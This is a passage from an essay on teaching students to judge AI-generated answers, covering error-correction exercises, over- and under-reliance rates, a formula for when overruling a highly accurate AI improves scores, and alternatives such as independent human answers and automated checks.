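The other method is to have students find and explain errors in worked solutions. This is much closer to judging an AI answer, because the student reads a complete argument and must decide where it goes wrong. In an experiment by Adams and colleagues (2014), 208 middle school students worked on decimals. Some solved problems and received feedback, while others found, explained and corrected the mistakes of an imaginary student. The two groups did about equally well on an immediate test, but a week later the students who had corrected mistakes scored higher. They were also better at judging whether their own answers were right.

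These students had been told to look for a mistake, and the mistakes came from common misconceptions. A chatbot's errors may follow different patterns, and they sound more confident than a classmate's would. But the method is a promising place to start because it teaches the subject and how to check answers together.

Complete beginners need some help with this kind of training. Große and Renkl (2007) gave learners a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. Learners who already knew a fair amount benefited from the mixture, while those who knew little did better when the researchers marked the errors for them. If an error isn't marked, a beginner may learn it as correct.

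In *Pilot Study on Generative AI and Critical Thinking in Higher Education Classrooms*, Lamberti, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this method with AI. Students in two introductory data science courses at George Mason University had to analyse, criticise and revise AI-generated solutions, and some first watched a 15-minute video lesson on AI output. Only 21 of the 74 students took part. The researchers analysed only one course, in which six students had the video and four did not.

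The students with the video scored significantly higher, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed students who had never handed in the assignment. Both groups did the exercise, so the comparison could only have shown whether the video helped. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence on whether criticising AI solutions improves judgement, although it does show that the exercise fits into an ordinary course.

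### An exercise scored by both error rates

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends that students repeatedly practise judging AI output that is right, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason. Here is what that could look like in a lesson on percentages.

| Question | AI's answer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A coat costs £80. What does it cost after a 25 percent reduction? | £60, because 25 percent of 80 is 20 | Right |
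| What is 15 percent of 60? | 90, because 60 × 1.5 = 90 | Plainly wrong |
| A price rises by 20 percent and then falls by 20 percent. How does it compare with the original price? | It is the same, because the changes cancel out | Subtly wrong |
| A shop takes 10 percent off and adds 20 percent tax. Does the order matter? | No, because −10 + 20 makes +10 percent either way | Right for a bad reason |

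Each type tests something different. A careful reader can spot the error in the second answer, because 15 percent of a number can't be larger than the number. Spotting the error in the third takes some knowledge, because the second change applies to a larger amount. A price of £100 rises by 20 percent to £120, then falls by 20 percent of £120, or £24, to £96. The right answer is there to catch students who have become too suspicious.

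In the last case, the order doesn't matter, but the total change is 8 percent, not 10. Multiplying the price by 0.9 and 1.2 in either order gives 1.08 times the original. The AI added the percentages instead of multiplying these factors, the same misconception that led to the wrong answer about the rise and fall. A student who accepts this reasoning is likely to get the next problem wrong.

Students should therefore judge separately whether each answer is right and whether its explanation justifies it. If they could only accept or reject the answer, a student who rejected a correct answer because of its bad reasoning would count as under-relying, despite having understood more than a student who accepted it without reading the explanation. The teacher can calculate the two error rates from the students' judgements of the answers and score their judgements of the explanations separately.

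A full set might contain eight wrong answers, four of them plainly wrong, and twelve right answers, four of them with bad reasons. The table shows invented results for one student before training and after two possible lessons.

| | Wrong answers accepted (of 8) | Right answers rejected (of 12) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 1 | 75% | 8% | 17 points |
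| After a lesson on AI's mistakes | 3 | 6 | 38% | 50% | 13 points |
| After a lesson on percentages | 3 | 1 | 38% | 8% | 54 points |

The student judges 13 of the 20 answers correctly before training, 11 after the lesson on AI's mistakes and 16 after the lesson on percentages. A teacher who counted only the errors the student caught would conclude that the two lessons worked equally well.

With eight wrong answers, a single verdict changes a student's over-reliance rate by 12.5 points, so the rates are more informative for a class than for one student. The test after the lesson should use new questions, and a second class that has not yet had the lesson should take the same test. Otherwise the teacher can't tell whether students have become better at judging answers or just remember the earlier questions.

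Students doing an exercise like this also know that there are errors to find, which they don't know when they use a chatbot in the ordinary way. A teacher could test the habit of checking as well as the ability by announcing at the start of term that some of the AI help provided with homework will contain mistakes, without saying which. Students would then have to check the help while concentrating on the homework itself. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such practice changes how students use their own chatbots months later.

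### When should schools teach the subject first?

The results favour teaching the basics of a subject before asking students to judge AI answers in it. In Steinbach and colleagues' study, prior knowledge helped learners recognise wrong feedback, and in Große and Renkl's, beginners needed someone to point out the errors. A sensible order would be for students to practise without AI first, then study faulty answers with the mistakes marked, and then judge answers without any marking.

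Checks that need little knowledge of the subject, such as running code or opening a citation, can be taught much earlier than checks that need more. Students may also be more willing to use them. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them was easier than solving the problem.

People who know more about a subject may also reject more good advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people without tutoring experience made decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, the tutors were more likely than the others to make wrong decisions in three of the versions compared. There was no significant difference when the AI explained its reasoning in text. A course that makes students more expert should therefore still test whether they accept good answers.

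Teaching how AI systems work is less effective than teaching the subject, at least in a short lesson. Haritz and colleagues propose building calibrated trust by having learners sort objects by hand, draw the decision rules and then build a model. That is a much deeper lesson than a text about ChatGPT, so the Estonian result does not refute their proposal. But they base it on theories of learning, not on a test of whether students who follow it catch more errors.

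### What should schools assess?

A finished piece of work no longer shows whether a student can judge AI output, since the AI may have written it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends that students explain, verify and modify the work, and account for how they made it. A programming student might have to write their own tests for AI-generated code, then return two weeks later and change what the program does. The paper also recommends mixing tasks that restrict AI with tasks that permit or require it. The tasks without AI matter most here because they show whether students know enough to check AI output.

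Questionnaires are a poor way to assess this skill. Clerc and colleagues found almost no correlation between how pupils rated their own relationship with AI and how they scored on the science problems (*r* = .01). Schools would do better to record what students do, using Blanchard and colleagues' distinction as a guide. A student who never doubts an answer needs different teaching from one who doubts it but doesn't check it, or from one who checks it but misses the error.

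Official definitions of AI literacy differ in how much of this they require. The European Union's AI Act, quoted by Haritz and colleagues, defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A student could meet much of this definition by knowing that chatbots make mistakes, which most of the students in this research presumably knew.

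The draft AI literacy framework for schools that the OECD and the European Commission published in May 2025 is more demanding. It calls for learners to evaluate whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI produces. Accepting and rejecting correspond to the two error rates, so a school could test them with an exercise like the one on percentages. Revising is harder, because the student has to find the mistake and know how to correct it.

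## Does checking still matter as AI becomes more accurate?

Suppose a chatbot is right on 95 percent of the questions in a course and a student is right on 70 percent. If their mistakes are independent, the chatbot alone is right on 28.5 percent of the questions and the student alone on 3.5 percent. A student who overrules the chatbot will therefore usually replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the odds get worse as the chatbot improves. On this view, people who try to correct AI's remaining errors will do more harm than good.

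A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), supports this objection. When people were more accurate than the AI, people working with the AI did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, people working with it did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

Students also lose marks by ignoring good advice. In the quiz conversations that Zheng and colleagues analysed, this led to more wrong answers than following bad advice did.

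### How accurate are current models?

The best models now do well even on questions that researchers chose because models fail them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Individual people with pen and paper got 90.8 percent right on the 136 initial questions, from which the researchers wrote the rest. The researchers had kept only initial questions that at least three out of four people could solve.

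The questions come in groups of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four correctly on four tries each, the average for the top five models fell to 86 percent. One wrong answer in sixteen tries fails the whole group, so a student who asks such a question once faces an error rate of 2 to 4 percent, not 14 percent.

AI can also be highly accurate on much harder questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right in a single run. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and the model was right every time. If specialists can be wrong when they disagree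 with a model about a problem they wrote themselves, a student's disagreement is weak evidence that the model has made a mistake.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by a model on six physics tests and attributed only 19 to the model. In 95 cases, the model was right and the grading was wrong. In the other 194, the question or the official solution was faulty, so those cases don't show that the model was right.

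Accuracy still varies by task. After the physicists removed or repaired the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged between 79 and 95 percent, depending on the test. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on deriving published physics results, and the models solved 49 to 68 percent of the problems completely. Figures from courses are harder to find and soon become outdated. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined GPT-4's feedback on a statistics mock exam from January 2024. About 7 percent of the comments contained errors, although the model had the correct answers. For a well-defined question to a strong current model, 95 percent is a reasonable working estimate of accuracy.

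### When does overruling the AI pay?

Whether a student gains by checking depends on four proportions:

- *a*, the share of the AI's answers that are right
- *d*, the share of its wrong answers that the student rejects
- *f*, the share of its right answers that the student rejects
- *h*, how often the student's own replacement is right after a rejection

A student who accepts everything scores *a*. A student who checks does better when the AI is wrong, the student rejects its answer and the replacement is right, which happens on a share (1 − *a*)*dh* of the questions. The student does worse when the AI is right, the student rejects its answer and the replacement is wrong, which happens on a share *af*(1 − *h*). So

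gain from checking = (1 − *a*)*dh* − *af*(1 − *h*).

The table applies this to two students, a weak checker and a strong one, who use an AI that is right 95 percent of the time. The strong checker's figures are invented, and the weak checker's come from the experiment in which Puppart and Aru showed Estonian students right and wrong ChatGPT solutions to puzzles.

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
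|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (*d*) | 48% | 90% |
| Right answers rejected (*f*) | 28.5% | 5% |
| Replacements that are right (*h*) | 32% | 95% |
| Errors corrected, per 100 questions | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Errors introduced, per 100 questions | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Gain from checking | −18 points | +4 points |
| Final score | 77% | 99% |

The weak checker would do far better to accept every answer. Checking helps that student only if the AI is right less than about 44 percent of the time, while it helps the strong checker until the AI is right about 99.7 percent of the time. As AI becomes more accurate, students therefore need more skill for checking to be worthwhile, and the objection is correct about anyone without that skill.

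One number in the weak checker's column is an assumption. After students rejected ChatGPT's answer, Puppart and Aru removed it from the options, so the experiment can't show how often students who rejected a right answer would have found it themselves. The 32 percent comes only from cases where ChatGPT was wrong.

The conclusion does not depend much on this assumption. In Zheng and colleagues' quiz conversations, students who ignored good advice still answered correctly 43 percent of the time. If the weak checker did the same after rejecting a right answer, they would lose about 15 points instead of 18. To break even, they would have to recover the right answer in 97 percent of those cases. The loss might also be smaller in practice because half of the solutions in the experiment were wrong, and students would probably reject fewer answers from a more reliable chatbot.

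Even experts can fall below the break-even level. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. Some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time, checkers who disagreed at those rates would improve accuracy only if more than 81 percent of their replacement ratings were right.

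On a yes-or-no question, rejecting an answer leaves only one alternative, so the gain is (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten sets of such decisions, such as whether a video was a deepfake. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. It correctly contradicted a person's first judgement in 21 percent of cases, and people switched in only 34 percent of those. It wrongly contradicted them in 13 percent of cases, and they kept their own answer in 80 percent of those. On these averages, people lost about 14 right answers per 100 decisions by keeping their first judgement and saved about 10.

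### Finding an error is easier than fixing it

One of the Estonian puzzles shows why students who reject a wrong answer often fail to find the right one. Tiit thinks his clock is 5 minutes fast, but it is 10 minutes slow. Leo thinks his clock is 10 minutes slow, but it is 5 minutes fast. Tiit looks at his clock and believes it is 12:00. What time does Leo think it is?

ChatGPT began by claiming that Tiit's clock showed 11:55. A student can see that this is wrong, because a clock Tiit believes to be fast must show a later time than 12:00, so it shows 12:05. The student still has to work out that the real time is 12:15, that Leo's clock therefore shows 12:20, and that Leo adds 10 minutes and believes it is 12:30. Of the 36 students, 18 rejected ChatGPT's answer, but only one of those 18 chose 12:30. On an easier puzzle about four people's ages, 10 of the 15 students who rejected the wrong answer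 found the right one.

Outside an experiment, students who reject an answer can get a new one by opening the textbook, asking a teacher, or pointing out the faulty step and having the chatbot try again. Any of these can raise *h* without making the student better at the subject.

Students can also check an answer without overruling it. *f* should fall if they treat a disagreement as a reason to look further and change the answer only when they can point to the mistake. Reading an answer closely doesn't add to the harm in the formula, which comes from unjustified rejections.

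### Where people and models make different mistakes

The example of the 70 percent student assumed that people and models make mistakes independently. A student has better reason to overrule a model on questions that are easy for people and hard for AI. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to get right the types of question that people most often got wrong (a rank correlation of −.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people find easy. The researchers had selected questions that made models fail, so the comparison shows which types are relatively hard for each, not how accurate either is in everyday use.

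About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. If a chatbot misreads an axis on a graph or miscounts the resistors in a circuit diagram, the student should trust their own eyes more than the chatbot's overall accuracy would suggest. In another 8 percent, the model missed a changed detail in a familiar puzzle and solved the original version, or accepted a false premise. A student can catch some of these errors by comparing the answer with the exact wording of the question.

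Wrong AI answers usually contain no sign of doubt. When OpenAI's models got a question wrong, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 7 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 39 percent for Anthropic's. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedge when they are right, so hedging may not be a useful sign that an answer is wrong.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) shows mathematically that a person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if one can identify and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, the researchers also found a "dominance trap", in which working with a much stronger AI discourages people from making corrections that could still improve the result. People may therefore stop correcting the AI even on questions where they have the advantage.

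### Rare errors are harder to notice

The formula also keeps *d* fixed, but people may catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rare. The best evidence comes from visual search, where people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the trials contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to missing more targets when targets are rare.

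*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but they did not become reliably worse at telling targets from other items. Needing more evidence makes people miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. If people judge AI answers in the same way, both *d* and *f* will fall as AI improves.

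Becoming more reluctant to reject AI answers could help some students. Suppose a student rejects 90 percent of an AI's wrong answers and 20 percent of its right ones, and the student's replacements are right 80 percent of the time. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, checking lowers the student's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If the student instead rejects 70 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones, they catch fewer errors, but checking raises their accuracy by 1.9 points. Some apparent complacency may therefore be a sensible response to a reliable system.

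Inattention is harder to defend. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. A student who has read forty correct explanations in a row may skim the next one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies research on such searches to AI output and argues that greater accuracy can make checking more expensive. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI improves.

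The search research also suggests that practising with an answer key may backfire when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people received feedback after every trial, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. Students who practise on a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time might likewise learn mainly to accept its answers. Practice sets should therefore contain many more errors than students normally meet. In earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues, brief periods of feedback on frequent targets made people more willing to report targets, even after targets became rare again.

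All of this is indirect evidence about chatbots, because following an argument is different from scanning an image. The average effect in the meta-analysis may also be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

### Some errors cost more than others

Checking also takes time, which the formula leaves out. If the strong checker spends two minutes on each of 100 answers, they spend 200 minutes to get four more right, or about 50 minutes for each. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99 percent, each extra right answer takes about five and a half hours. That would be a poor use of time for a practice quiz but might be well worth it for a drug dose or a calculation that a bridge depends on.

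But high stakes alone do not justify overruling the AI. If a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether it comes from the AI or the student, the weak checker's 18-point loss becomes more serious as the stakes rise. High stakes favour checking when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than questioning a right one. Phoning a pharmacist about a correct dose wastes ten minutes, while accepting a wrong one could kill someone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* notes that doctors usually weigh false alarms and missed diagnoses differently. In such cases, the student needs enough judgement to know when to ask for help, which is less than they would need to correct the dose themselves.

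### Work without an answer key

The case for deferring to AI is clearest when a question has one right answer. A research question, an essay plan or an app design may have many acceptable answers, so *a* has no obvious value. One app design might be faster and another easier to maintain, and the choice depends on what the project needs.

Chandra and colleagues see this even in theoretical physics, where their best model was nearly perfect at calculations it was given. Before calculating, a physicist has to choose a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a solvable problem. In the researchers' experience, AI agents asked to invent problems focus on details that physicists find dull, and are not good at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. The researchers could not quantify these impressions. They also note that agents have already solved important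 open problems in mathematics, so this limit may be temporary.

Open-ended work also takes a different skill from catching errors. Someone can be good at finding the wrong step in a proof and have no idea which theorem is worth proving. If AI takes over more of the well-defined work, the students' argument that cognitive skills matter because AI answers need checking is strongest if checking includes judging whether an answer is useful as well as whether it is right.

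### Checking can teach without raising the score

A student who reworks a correct AI solution and gets the same result gains no marks but practises the method. This kind of extra effort may also explain why wrong feedback helped the learners in Steinbach and colleagues' experiment. Chandra and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for new researchers. Problems like theirs used to make good first projects, but supervisors should now assign them only if everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem, not to get the answer.

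This kind of practice could eventually turn a weak checker into a strong one, and students can do it without replacing the AI's answer. But this reason for checking differs from the one students give, because it would hold even if the AI never made mistakes, as long as the knowledge was worth having for another purpose.

### Could something else do the checking?

Berger and colleagues propose having people solve problems independently instead of judging AI advice. One person answers without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten sets of decisions, this did better than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

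A majority vote among the AI and two people would not always be more accurate than the AI alone. If all mistakes were independent, the AI were right 95 percent of the time, and each person were right 70 percent of the time, the vote would be right about 89 percent of the time. Each person would need to be right more than about 81 percent of the time for the vote to improve on the AI. This method removes the need to evaluate the AI's explanation, but it makes knowledge of the subject more important.

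Software can take over some checks entirely. A program can run tests on code, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language. Kelly and colleagues cite formally verified AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such tools don't become less reliable when the work is long or repetitive, but a person still has to choose the tests or make sure that the formal statement matches the original question.

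Other models can check a wider range of work, though less reliably. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a model checked 800 real reports, and 56.5 percent of the problems it flagged were genuine. A person had to dismiss the rest, but the review was still faster than proofreading without AI. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, although they may also have been more careful in other ways. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), missing steps were the hardest type of reasoning error for both people and models to detect.

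A clearer display of the AI's work may not help much either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people looked for errors in the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A redesigned display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

*Flow-by-Flow* argues that delegating the checks doesn't remove the need for a person to check, because someone must then verify the checker, and so on until an accountable person reviews the result. That seems too strong as a general rule. People rely on calculators and thermometers without verifying them, and an employer can answer for a system's results without rechecking each one. Accountability gives people a reason to test the system's reliability, but that takes a different skill from judging every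 answer.

Checking that the AI has answered the question the person meant to ask is hard to hand over completely. Ansari and colleagues describe a physics problem that asked for the sum of three numbers called symmetry factors. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors, 48, 16 and 128, but then added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. A student who could not have calculated any of the factors could still have noticed that the question asked for the sum of the factors themselves, which is 192.
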